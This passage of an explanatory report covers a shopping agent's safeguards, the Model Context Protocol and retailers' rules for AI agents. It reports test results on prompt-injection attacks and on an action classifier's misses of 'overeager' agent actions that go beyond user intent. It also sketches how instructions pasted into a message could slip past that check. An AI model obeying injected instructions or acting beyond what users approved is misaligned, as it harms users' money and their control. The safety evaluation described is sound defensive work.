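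Withholding the owner's password from Duet is stronger protection than telling a model to be careful. InfoQ (2026) summarises Anthropic's general view that training, instructions and classifiers can influence a model's behaviour but can't guarantee it, while restrictions on what an agent can reach set a firm limit. If a page tricks Duet into trying to reveal the password, the attempt fails because Duet doesn't have it. Duet can still misuse an account it is signed in to, so the owner also depends on the approval card and the action classifier.

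Anthropic warns that attackers could imitate the password form. A real form appears only in Claude's app or website, during a sign-in that the user started. Users should not type a password into a form that arrives by email or appears when they haven't tried to sign in.

The model has to see some private information, such as the owner's emails and financial records, so a second classifier checks outgoing messages and browser uploads for sensitive details. Anthropic also instructs the model never to share full card numbers, passwords, bank account numbers or government identification numbers, even if the user asks. The model needs the user's explicit consent to share other private information, such as health and financial details, but an instruction to send it can count as consent.

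If the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic admits these checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages during the preview. Anthropic does not seem to have published a rate for either error.

### How well the action classifier works

Anthropic tested the action classifier in Claude Code, so the results cover programming commands, not purchases. In the earliest published tests, the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, an older Claude model. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested it by inserting simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the attacks, and Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

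| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Apollo's attacks, before strengthening | 12% | Not given |
| Apollo's attacks, after strengthening | 7% | Not given |

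The 17% miss rate is the most useful figure for judging how the classifier handles an agent that tries too hard to help, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". But the classifier missed about nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between roughly 10% and 30%. Apollo made its attacks deliberately difficult, so the 7% does not estimate how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

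In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated a vague request, or earlier approval of a similar action, as the user's permission. The same mistake would be easy to make with purchases, because businesses often buy the same things again. Duet's rule that each payment needs its own approval is a sensible protection against it.

Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter by using only the first stage, which missed just 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage greatly reduced interruptions but let more overeager actions through. Anthropic says the classifier does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

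### How well Claude resists prompt injection

Duet's defences against hidden instructions come from Anthropic's research on Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude use a person's web browser. Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain malicious instructions and rewards it for refusing to follow them. Classifiers also scan pages for such instructions, and human testers look for new kinds of attack.

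Anthropic tested the extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Opus 4.5 and no other safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic's improved safeguards cut this to 1.4%. The company did not report a false-alarm rate. It warned that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

Anthropic has released several Opus models since then, and they are much harder to trick. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against an Opus 5 browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model in Duet, reports results similar to or better than Opus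 5's on every prompt injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions, which should also reduce overeager behaviour.

An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested Claude Code with the action classifier switched on. It tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, with aims such as stealing data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

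This result is limited evidence of the classifier's effect, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. With the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, which is about two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. Trajectory Labs also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so attacks designed for the newer models might work better. It used its own browser tools, so the test did not cover the safeguards in Anthropic's browser products.

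Pasted text is a weak spot, however. If a user copies something containing malicious instructions into a message, Opus 5.5 obeys them more often than earlier models did. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's system card calling this a regression from Opus 5, but the blog could not find a figure for its size.

Users will probably paste text into Duet less often than into an ordinary chat, because Duet can read emails through connectors. But the café owner might still paste in a supplier's offer that contains malicious instructions and write "deal with this". The action classifier may not help much then, because it relies on the user's messages to work out what the user wants, and the malicious instructions would be in one of those messages.

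Anthropic says that red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and an outside firm tested Duet itself. The company also rewards people who report security flaws in Duet through its public bug bounty programme. It does not appear to have published any results from these tests, such as a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. The figures for Opus 5.5 are encouraging, but they don't measure how often the whole system would stop a bad purchase.

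### Do people read the approval cards?

The obvious objection to relying on approval cards is that people stop reading them. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests when Anthropic first reported the figure, and 97% by August 2026. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cited the 93% figure to argue that human oversight of agents was not working as designed.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people approve requests without reading them carefully, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is stronger evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the action classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

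The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since most testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. Human review added little to the classifier because the testers caught only six commands that it had missed.

Duet's users may review payments more carefully than the testers reviewed commands, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had no money at stake. A request to pay a county $640 is also much easier to understand than a programming command. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests, so people seem to consider larger decisions more carefully. However, some of those users may have rejected a plan because they wanted a different one, not because they spotted a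 danger.

Anthropic accepts the objection in its description of Duet's safeguards. It calls approval fatigue "a serious issue" because too many requests teach people to tap through them, and it promises to keep adjusting how often Duet asks. The action classifier is a more substantial response because it can handle routine actions and leave fewer decisions to the user. The day after Duet's launch, Anthropic announced that a similar automated check would become the default in most Claude apps.

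That approach can't reduce the number of payment requests while every payment needs approval. An owner who buys cups, milk and napkins from three suppliers will get at least three requests, and may soon approve them out of habit. A spending limit, like the one Walmart plans to offer its customers, would avoid some of these requests but let small mistakes through.

### What the approval card leaves out

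A careful user can check the amount, the seller, and whether the described product is the one they wanted. For a message, they can check the text and the recipients. These checks should catch a price ten times too high or an email addressed to the wrong investor.

Because Duet's browser is hidden, the user can't see how Duet chose the purchase, and the card doesn't have to show the offers Duet passed over. If Duet proposes a box of cups for $84 and another supplier sells the same box for $71, the user will overpay even if the card is accurate.

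None of the safeguards is designed to catch this. The action classifier checks whether the owner wanted cups, not whether the price was good, and nobody has attacked Duet or leaked anything. The owner has to rely on Claude to choose products well, which depends on the model's skill and any biases it may have.

For a large purchase, users can reasonably ask Duet which alternatives it considered and what they cost. A quick search of their own is a more reliable check, because Duet may have missed a better offer.

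## What is the Model Context Protocol, and does Anthropic control it?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. A shop that supports it can let an agent search its products and place orders without clicking through the website. Anthropic created MCP, and its employees still have more say over the specification than those of any other company. But Anthropic can't charge for the standard or stop a competitor from using it, and since December 2025 MCP has been part of a foundation that OpenAI helped set up.

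### The problem MCP addresses

Without a shared standard, developers have to write a separate link between every AI application and every service. If five AI applications each need to reach 20 services, such as Gmail, QuickBooks and a paper cup supplier, that takes 5 × 20 = 100 links. With MCP, developers add support for the standard once to each application and each service, which takes 5 + 20 = 25 implementations. Adding a 21st service takes one more implementation instead of five more links.

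The services still don't offer identical tools. One shop may call its search tool `search_products` and another `find_items`, with different options. An ordinary program written for the first shop wouldn't work with the second, but a language model can read the second shop's tool description and work out how to use the tool. MCP therefore only has to standardise how applications request these descriptions and use the tools.

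### Hosts, clients, servers and tools

The host is the application the user interacts with, such as the Claude app. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) says the host manages permissions and is responsible for getting the user's consent. The host contains clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server, so a host connected to both Gmail and a cup supplier runs two clients.

An MCP server is a program that makes a service available to AI applications. The cup supplier could run one on the internet, much as it runs a website. A tool is a single operation that the server offers, such as searching the catalogue. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of the information it needs.

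This arrangement limits what a shop learns about its customers. The full conversation stays with the host, and one server can't see into another. The supplier receives a search for 12-ounce cups but has no access to the café owner's emails to investors. The supplier could still learn private details if the model included them in a request, so MCP's developers recommend that applications show users the information before sending it.

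### Ordering paper cups over MCP

Suppose the supplier's server has tools for searching, filling a basket and ordering. The messages below are invented illustrations, based on the current version of the specification, dated 28 July 2026. A product search might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_products",
    "arguments": { "query": "paper cups", "size_oz": 12 }
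  }
}
```

A real request would also include the protocol version and some details about the client. The whole order, simplified further, could go as follows.

| Step | Client's request (illustration) | Server's reply (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | `server/discover` | Version 2026-07-28, tools available |
| List of tools | `tools/list` | `search_products`, `create_basket`, `add_item`, `place_order` |
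| Product search | `search_products`: paper cups, 12 oz | One case, product `CUP-12`, $84 |
| New cart | `create_basket` | Basket `bsk_71` |
| Item added | `add_item`: `bsk_71`, `CUP-12`, quantity 1 | $84 plus $9 delivery |
| Order | `place_order`: `bsk_71` | `input_required`: "Place this order for $93?" |
| Confirmation | `place_order`: `bsk_71`, answer "accept" | Order 5520 placed |

The model doesn't contact the supplier itself. It only chooses the tools, and the client sends each request.

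The connection step is optional. Older guides to MCP describe a compulsory handshake that opened a session, but the July version dropped both. According to the project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), any copy of a server can now handle any request. This helps a large shop spread its traffic over many computers.

Without a session, the server can't tell from the connection which shopping basket a request is about. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server solves this by issuing a basket number, which the model repeats in each later request. If the basket has expired, the server should return an error the model can interpret, so that the model can start a new basket.

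The last two rows show a server pausing an order to ask for confirmation. In the release announcement, the database company Supabase welcomed this feature as a way to show users the cost of a new project before creating it. A shop can use it the same way but doesn't have to. A simpler server might place the order as soon as it receives the first `place_order` request.

### How a shop knows whose account to use

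A supplier may let anyone search its catalogue, but it needs to know who is ordering. Authorisation is optional in MCP. When a server on the internet requires it, the usual method is based on OAuth 2.1, a framework for giving one program limited access to an account held elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure, which for the café owner would go roughly like this:

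1. The client sends a request without a token. The supplier's server refuses it and points the client to an authorisation server, the system that handles sign-ins.
2. The client opens a sign-in page in a browser. The owner signs in and agrees to the access requested.
3. The authorisation server issues a temporary code, which the client exchanges for an access token.
4. The client attaches the token to every later request.

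The token works only for the server it was issued for, so a token for the cup supplier is useless at the milk supplier.

Tokens can also carry limited permissions. The owner might let an agent search and read past orders but not place new ones. If the agent tried to order, the server could reject the request and name the missing permission, and the client could ask the owner to grant it. A server may also leave the ordering tool off the list it shows to an agent without that permission.

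None of this guarantees that the server belongs to the right company. Servers report their own names, and Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns developers not to rely on these names for security. A fraudster could give a server the cup supplier's name, so it is safest to use a link from the supplier's own website.

### What MCP leaves open

The access token shows that the owner let an agent place orders, but not that the owner agreed to this case of cups for $93. The supplier's server can request confirmation, but the client sends the answer, and the server can't determine whether a person pressed a button or the software answered automatically.

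The Model Context Protocol overview includes the principle that users must explicitly consent to all data access and operations. However, the protocol's more detailed rules for tools state only that a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool's use. In technical standards, "should" marks a strong recommendation, not a requirement. Claude Duet's rule that the user approves every payment is therefore Anthropic's policy, and another company's agent could use the same server without requiring that approval.

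The core specification doesn't define a standard way to pay, either. The supplier's `place_order` tool could charge a card on file, return a link to a checkout page, or take a payment token as an input. Two shops can both support MCP but expect payment in different ways, and an agent may be able to handle only one of those ways.

MCP also doesn't settle who loses money after a mistake, which still depends on the shop's terms, the payment provider's terms and the law. If someone kept a log of the MCP messages, it could help to show whether the agent ordered the wrong cups or the shop sent them by mistake.

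These omissions are reasonable in a standard that people also use for calendars and databases, but a shop that wants orders from many different agents needs more than MCP.

### The standards written for commerce

At a panel in April 2026, Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who helps run MCP, predicted that "there's not going to be one protocol through them all", according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). This is already true in commerce, where companies have proposed several standards for the parts of a purchase that MCP does not cover. Most of these standards can be used alongside MCP.

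| Standard | Main backers at launch | What it covers | Use with MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI, Stripe | Checkout between an agent and a seller | A seller can offer the checkout as MCP tools |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google, Shopify, large retailers | Product discovery, checkout and service after the sale | MCP can carry its messages |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, payment companies | Proof of what the user authorised | Can add that proof to a purchase made over MCP |
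| WebMCP | Engineers at Google and Microsoft | Tools that a web page offers to an agent in the browser | Separate, but a shop can offer both |

OpenAI and Stripe released ACP in September 2025, together with a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. The agent sends the seller a list of items and a delivery address, and the seller replies with prices, tax and delivery options. Once the buyer confirms, the agent sends a payment token, and the seller accepts or declines the order. The seller remains the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale.

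Both UCP and ACP cover checkout, but UCP also covers more of the purchase. Google developed it with Shopify and retailers including Target and Walmart, and announced it in January 2026. A seller publishes a profile of what its systems can do, such as applying a discount or tracking an order, and the agent reads the profile to find the functions that it and the seller both support. Because the two standards have different backers, a shop that wants customers from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini may end up supporting both.

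AP2, which Google introduced in September 2025, records a user's consent in digitally signed mandates. The café owner can sign for the exact basket and price if present, or sign an instruction in advance, such as to buy a case of cups when the price falls below $80. The seller and the payment company can check the signature later, which gives them far better evidence than an "accept" message from the client. AP2 still doesn't determine who has to pay when the agent misunderstands.

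WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that borrows MCP's idea of tools but doesn't use a separate MCP server. Instead, the shop's web page provides functions to the browser's agent, such as one for adding cups to the basket. The agent can use that function instead of looking for the right button. *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents* (Mecozzi and Kaliski, September 2026) describes how Stripe used WebMCP to speed up agents' purchases in the browser. WebMCP could suit Duet, which uses a browser when a shop has no connector, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that Duet's browser supports it.

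A single purchase could combine several of these standards. An agent might use UCP to find the cups and check out, while MCP carries the messages and an AP2 mandate records the owner's consent.

MCP is the only one of the five that Anthropic clearly supports. Anthropic may back some of the others too, but it seems to have made no public commitment to any of them. Duet's apparent use of Stripe's Link wallet doesn't amount to support for ACP, because a virtual card from Link works at an ordinary checkout. Still, if a shop offers its ACP or UCP checkout as MCP tools, Claude could in principle use them. It would probably run into difficulty at the payment step, when the shop required a payment token or mandate that Anthropic's software couldn't supply.

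### From Anthropic's project to a shared standard

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation*. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers invented the protocol. Anthropic published the specification openly from the start. According to GitHub, this is why MCP grew rapidly and why companies such as Microsoft could help develop it.

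Rivals adopted MCP within a year. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, and it had more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. Its Python and TypeScript software kits had more than 97 million downloads a month. By July 2026, the main kits covered four programming languages and had close to half a billion downloads a month. These figures show heavy use by developers, but they don't measure how many people use the kits, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly.

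Anthropic began to formalise how the project is run in July 2025. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced a governance model and a procedure for anyone to propose changes. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts the Linux operating system's kernel and many other shared software projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cloudflare and Bloomberg.

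The same people continued to run MCP after the donation. The foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but Model Context Protocol (2025) explained that MCP would keep full autonomy over its technical direction. Four months later, Soria Parra told the April panel that "little has actually changed" in the project's governance.

### Who decides on changes now

A small group called the core maintainers meets every two weeks and votes on proposed changes to the Model Context Protocol specification. Two of its members, the lead maintainers, can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. The project's governance rules call the lead maintainer role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking title common in open-source software.

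In early December 2026 the lead maintainers were Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both of Anthropic. Delimarsky joined Anthropic from Microsoft and became the second lead in April, as Model Context Protocol (2026) announced. Six other people complete the group:

- **Anthropic:** Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton
- **AWS:** Clare Liguori
- **Google:** Kurtis Van Gent
- **Microsoft:** Caitie McCaffrey
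- **OpenAI:** Nick Cooper

Anthropic's employees therefore hold four of the eight places, including the two most powerful, going by affiliations published between January and April 2026. The places belong to individuals, not their employers, so Soria Parra would keep his veto if he moved to Google.

The rules make it harder to change how the project is run. Only a lead maintainer can propose such a change, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve it. That means six of the eight voters, so Anthropic's four would need at least two votes from other companies. LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that holds the project, must also agree. The leads could weaken this check by removing core maintainers who oppose them, but the other companies would see it, because leads are supposed to explain their reasoning publicly.

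According to Model Context Protocol's *Posts*, the project will publish a new version of the specification every March and September, starting on 30 March 2027. A proposal that isn't ready will wait for a later version.

### How much control Anthropic has

Anthropic wrote MCP, but that gives it little power today. The specification is under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, copy and modify it for free, and Anthropic can't withdraw that permission from a competitor.

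Anthropic's influence over the specification is much stronger, so MCP is not fully neutral. Two Anthropic employees can block a change that every other company wants, such as a payment feature that suits OpenAI or Google better. Soria Parra also chairs the foundation's technical committee, according to Google Cloud's *David Soria Parra*.

In practice, other companies have shaped important parts of it. In January 2026, Van Gent, of Google, was leading the proposal to remove sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026), and that became the main change in the July version. AWS contributed an extension for long-running jobs. The leads also have a practical reason not to favour Anthropic too openly, because the other companies could respond by copying the specification and developing their own version. A split would hurt everyone, since shops and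 AI companies would again have to support several standards, but companies as large as Google, Microsoft and Amazon could credibly threaten one.

Commercially, Anthropic controls Claude's side of the connection but not the shop's. It decides which servers appear in Claude's connector directory, and Anthropic's *What is MCP?* warns developers that meeting its standards doesn't guarantee a place. In December 2025 the directory listed just over 75 connectors, when there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers. Many were probably never submitted, but the gap shows that a shop that supports MCP doesn't automatically reach Claude's users.

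A shop that Anthropic leaves out can still sell through other agents. The cup supplier's server receives the same `search_products` request from Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, and can return the same products and prices to each. The supplier doesn't need Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic receives no fee for the use of MCP.

Retailers choose whether to treat all clients equally, however. A retailer can require every client to register and then give access only to some, as Walmart does by making its gateway invitation-only. MCP makes it easy for a retailer to serve all of Anthropic's rivals, but the retailer can still refuse to serve Anthropic.

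## Can Claude Duet shop at Walmart or Amazon?

Claude Duet probably can't use Walmart's Agent Gateway yet. By early December 2026, Meta's Muse was the only agent known to be buying through it, and neither Walmart nor Anthropic appears to have announced that Claude will too. Duet may still be able to buy from Walmart through its browser, much as a person would. Buying from Amazon is harder because its conditions of use prohibit AI agents that it hasn't authorised. Amazon has also blocked Muse and sued the AI company Perplexity over a similar agent.

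### How Walmart's gateway works

Walmart's Agent Gateway is a new MCP server for approved agents, according to *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian article that appears to translate a TechCrunch story. *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026) also reports that the gateway uses MCP.

A separate gateway lets agents avoid the slow customer website and should make them easier to manage. Walmart can tell which agent sent a request, limit what that agent receives, and block it without affecting human shoppers.

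According to Sizov (2026), in *ШІ агент Muse взявся обслуговувати Чорну п'ятницю Walmart*, the customer tells Muse what they want to buy, Muse sends the request to Walmart, and Walmart returns suitable products and helps fill a basket. KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping*, which relies on a report in The Verge, adds that Muse goes through Sparky, Walmart's shopping assistant. The customer then pays inside the conversation with a card saved in their Walmart account.

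This means Walmart does some of the choosing. In *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, Manic (2026) objects that Walmart decides which products Muse can pick from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. If the café owner asked for the cheapest 12-ounce cups and Walmart returned ten products, Muse could compare all ten and still miss a cheaper one that Walmart left out. A shopper on the website also depends on Walmart's ranking, but can keep scrolling or change the filters. An agent can do the same only if Walmart's tools allow it.

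Customers can't add just any agent to the gateway. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports that the beta was for companies and developers, and that an agent's developer needs an invitation. Customers need only a Walmart account. According to Reuters, they don't have to join Walmart+, the retailer's paid membership.

Walmart had already made agreements with individual AI companies. In 2025 it arranged to sell through ChatGPT, at first without fresh food, according to the market research firm EMARKETER. In January 2026, Walmart (2026) announced a partnership with Google that lets customers link their Walmart accounts to Gemini. Walmart can then suggest products based on their past purchases and combine the order with what is already in their basket. The gateway could spare Walmart from building a new integration for every agent, but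 Walmart still chooses which agents can use it.

### What an agent can see and spend

Walmart creates an Agent Profile automatically the first time an agent shops through the gateway, according to Rijo. The customer links the profile by signing in to Walmart, so the agent shouldn't need the password. With Muse, customers set up the profile, including a spending limit, when the agent first puts something in the basket. They can delete the profile at any time.

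By default, the customer approves every purchase, and a spending limit is optional. According to EconoTimes, Walmart may still ask the customer to confirm an order under the limit. The published accounts don't explain what would trigger this, though an unusual delivery address would be an obvious candidate.

Walmart compares a profile to an extra cardholder on a credit card. Both have a limit and a separate record of spending, but an agent, unlike a cardholder, never sees the card number.

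| | What an agent gets | What it doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Search results, at the same prices people pay | An explanation of the ranking |
| Past purchases | Help finding the customer's usual items | The broader purchase history |
| Payment | Use of a card saved in the account | Card details, or the ability to add or change a payment method |
| Other personal information | What the task requires and the customer allows | Everything else |

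The most unusual part is how Walmart handles past purchases. If a customer tends to buy sourdough, Walmart will help the agent find the usual loaf without showing it the customer's other purchases. This protects privacy only partly, because each answer reveals a habit. An agent that ordered a family's groceries for two months would learn most of what they regularly eat. KBY Technologies points out that the agent's own privacy policy applies to any information it receives, so Walmart's controls don't cover what Meta does with a conversation in Muse.

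### What Walmart requires of agents

Under Walmart's terms, an agent "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends". Duet's action classifier applies a similar test, but Walmart has less information to judge by because an MCP server doesn't receive the user's conversation with the agent. If an agent ordered 8-ounce cups for an owner who wanted 12-ounce ones, Walmart would see an ordinary order for 8-ounce cups. It would probably learn of the mistake only if the owner complained or returned the cups. The rule gives Walmart grounds to block a badly behaved agent, but it won't prevent many bad orders.

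Customers can use Walmart's normal returns process even if the agent did something they hadn't intended. This is more reassuring than Link's approach of sending the user to the agent's maker. But it may not add much protection, since a customer who ordered the wrong cups without an agent could return them the same way.

Walmart also promises not to charge more when an agent is buying. "We price products, not people," the company says, and it will show any offers and fees before the purchase. Without such a promise, a shop could raise its prices for agents whose users were unlikely to check what they were charged.

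### Did Agent Profiles arrive on time?

On a strict reading, the profiles were about two days late. *Walmart welcomes external AI agents* (James, 2026) reported that on 21 October Walmart promised them within the next month. They went live with Muse on 23 November. Reuters had paraphrased the promise as "next month", and by that reading Walmart met it with a week to spare. Either way, customers had the profiles before Black Friday on 27 November.

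Walmart first told The Verge that it had delayed the gateway's launch until 24 November, and then that the launch would go ahead on the 23rd. Its announcement came out on the 24th, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026).

At first, only Muse could shop through the gateway. Walmart called this "just the beginning" and said other agents and apps were "on the way". Sizov also reported in November that Walmart plans to admit more developers and AI platforms.

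### Three ways Duet might reach Walmart

Duet could in principle use the gateway, a connector in Claude, or its own browser.

| Route | What is documented | Does Walmart permit it? | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Gateway | It uses MCP, which Claude supports | Only for approved agents | Whether Anthropic has applied or Walmart has approved Claude |
| Claude connector | Duet can use the connectors in a user's Claude account | Ordering would need Walmart's cooperation | Whether a Walmart connector exists, and whether it could place orders |
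| Duet's browser | Duet can fill in forms on websites | Apparently, if Duet follows the terms for agents | Whether the site lets Duet through, and which card Duet could use |

Walmart's gateway would be the best route, and the technical obstacle is small because both sides already use MCP. But Walmart would have to approve Claude. Reuters named ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse as examples of assistants that could connect. Walmart plans to expand, so it could plausibly add Claude later, but that is a guess.

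If Walmart admitted Claude to the gateway, users would probably see it as a Walmart connector in Claude's directory. Another company could build a connector that searched Walmart's products, but it would need Walmart's cooperation to place orders in a customer's account. Claude subscribers can also add an MCP server by entering its address, but Walmart's server could reject the connection if Walmart hadn't invited Claude.

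The browser is the only route that might work without an agreement between the companies. In its announcement, as Rijo quotes it, Walmart acknowledges that "agents may shop on Walmart's site through a web browser". "May" could mean that Walmart allows this, or only that it happens. The first seems more likely, because Walmart has written rules for agents on its site and threatens to block only those that break them.

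A customer who shopped this way would lose most of the benefits of a profile. Duet would sign in as the customer, so its purchases would appear among the customer's own, and it could probably open the full order history. Walmart's spending limit presumably wouldn't apply, because it belongs to the profile Walmart creates when an agent uses the gateway.

Payment would be awkward too. On ordinary websites Duet seems to pay with a one-time card from Link, but Walmart forbids agents from adding or changing payment methods. If typing a new card number at checkout counts as adding one, Duet would have to use a card the user had already saved with Walmart, if Anthropic allows that. Duet would still have to show its own approval card, but the user would lose Link's fingerprint or face check because the payment wouldn't go through Link.

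### A $38 order under a $50 limit

This hypothetical example is inferred from the two companies' published rules. Suppose Walmart admits Duet to the gateway, and the café owner gives Duet a profile with a $50 limit. Duet finds a $38 box of napkins and prepares the order.

The order is under the limit, so Walmart would normally not ask for approval. But Anthropic requires Duet to get the user's approval for every payment, and the order has to satisfy both companies, so the owner still has to approve the napkins.

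| Order | Owner's setting at Walmart | Does Walmart ask? | Does Duet ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38 | Approve every purchase | Yes | Yes |
| $38 | $50 limit | Normally no | Yes |
| $62 | $50 limit | Presumably, unless it refuses the order | Yes |

If the owner kept Walmart's default setting, they might have to approve the same $38 order twice. The companies could avoid this by letting one approval count for both, but they haven't announced such an arrangement.

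Walmart's limit could catch a mistake, although it wouldn't remove any of Duet's approval requests. Suppose Duet put ten boxes in the basket instead of one, and the owner approved the $380 order without looking closely. The order would exceed the $50 limit, so Walmart should either refuse it or ask again. A low limit would make sense for Duet's users.

The protection the limit gave would depend on the period it covered, which Walmart didn't specify in October. Two $38 orders on the same day total $76, so a $50 daily limit would stop the second, while a $50 limit per order would allow both.

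With the same profile, another company's agent could place the $38 order without anyone looking at it, if the agent's developer allowed unattended purchases.

### Amazon's rules for agents

PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes agents' access as a decision for each retailer. Walmart and the grocery delivery company Instacart have joined Muse, while several travel and booking sites have blocked agents completely.

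Amazon began restricting AI companies' software well before Duet existed. According to EMARKETER, it changed its policies in 2025 to prohibit agents from imitating human behaviour or evading captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. On 30 July that year, it changed its website's code to stop Google's shopping tools from crawling its product listings. PYMNTS's *Amazon and Walmart Vie for AI Super Agent Status* reports that Amazon had taken similar precautions against bots from Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic.

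That November, Amazon blocked two more of OpenAI's bots, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). One fetches live information when a ChatGPT user asks a question, and the other supports OpenAI's search engine. Amazon did this in robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website bots should avoid. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding, so a bot can ignore it.

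Some of these measures applied to Anthropic, but they don't establish that Amazon blocks Duet. They were mostly about crawlers, which read public pages, while a shopping agent signs in to a customer's account and spends money.

Amazon has also acted against agents that buy, blocking Meta's Muse in September 2026, the month it launched. Muse users saw a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate Amazon's conditions of use, according to an AFP story in The Straits Times. Amazon said it had unsuccessfully asked Meta to leave Amazon's shop out of Muse. It also complained that Meta had no permission to use the site and that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing.

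Amazon was apparently willing to frustrate many people. Muse had more than 10 million downloads by 21 October, according to an analysis AFP attributed to Sensor Tower, which tracks app use.

### The lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity matters for Duet because it concerns whether a customer's permission is enough to let an agent use a retailer's site. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can sign in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyers wrote to Perplexity, accusing it of using the agent covertly and demanding that it stop. Amazon sued in November, alleging that Perplexity had taken steps to "conceal" its agents so that they could keep using the site.

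In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity from accessing Amazon's site through its Comet browser. The judge found strong evidence that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. By that reasoning, Duet would need Amazon's permission to place an order there, even if a café owner had approved the order.

The March ruling was preliminary, and Perplexity appealed. An appeals court paused the order within about a week while it considered the matter. There doesn't appear to be a final judgment, so the ruling is a warning to companies such as Anthropic but not settled law.

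Duet's case would also differ in some details. Comet runs on the user's computer, while Duet's browser runs on a remote virtual machine, which may make Duet easier for Amazon to recognise. Amazon's complaint about concealment might not apply if Duet identifies itself to the websites it visits, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have disclosed whether it does.

### Security, customer choice and advertising

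Amazon's security concern is reasonable. If an agent doesn't identify itself, a shop can't easily tell a customer's assistant from a thief's program using a stolen password, because both are software signed in to the customer's account. But that is a better reason to make agents identify themselves than to exclude them all. Walmart's profiles are one way to do this, although Walmart has so far tried them publicly with only one agent.

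Perplexity replied that a user's agent should have the same rights as the user. The argument is appealing because few people would object if the café owner asked an employee to order cups from the owner's Amazon account. Amazon answers that companies that shop for other people should do so openly and respect a shop's decision to refuse them. Shops also have practical reasons to treat software differently, since it can search thousands of products a minute and an employee can't.

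Perplexity also accused Amazon of wanting to keep people looking at its advertisements. Sellers pay Amazon to put their products in prominent places, and its advertising revenue was about $56 billion in 2024. An agent that reads a whole page of results and picks the cheapest suitable cups may ignore the sponsored ones. EMARKETER interpreted the restrictions on OpenAI's bots partly as an attempt to protect Amazon's advertising income.

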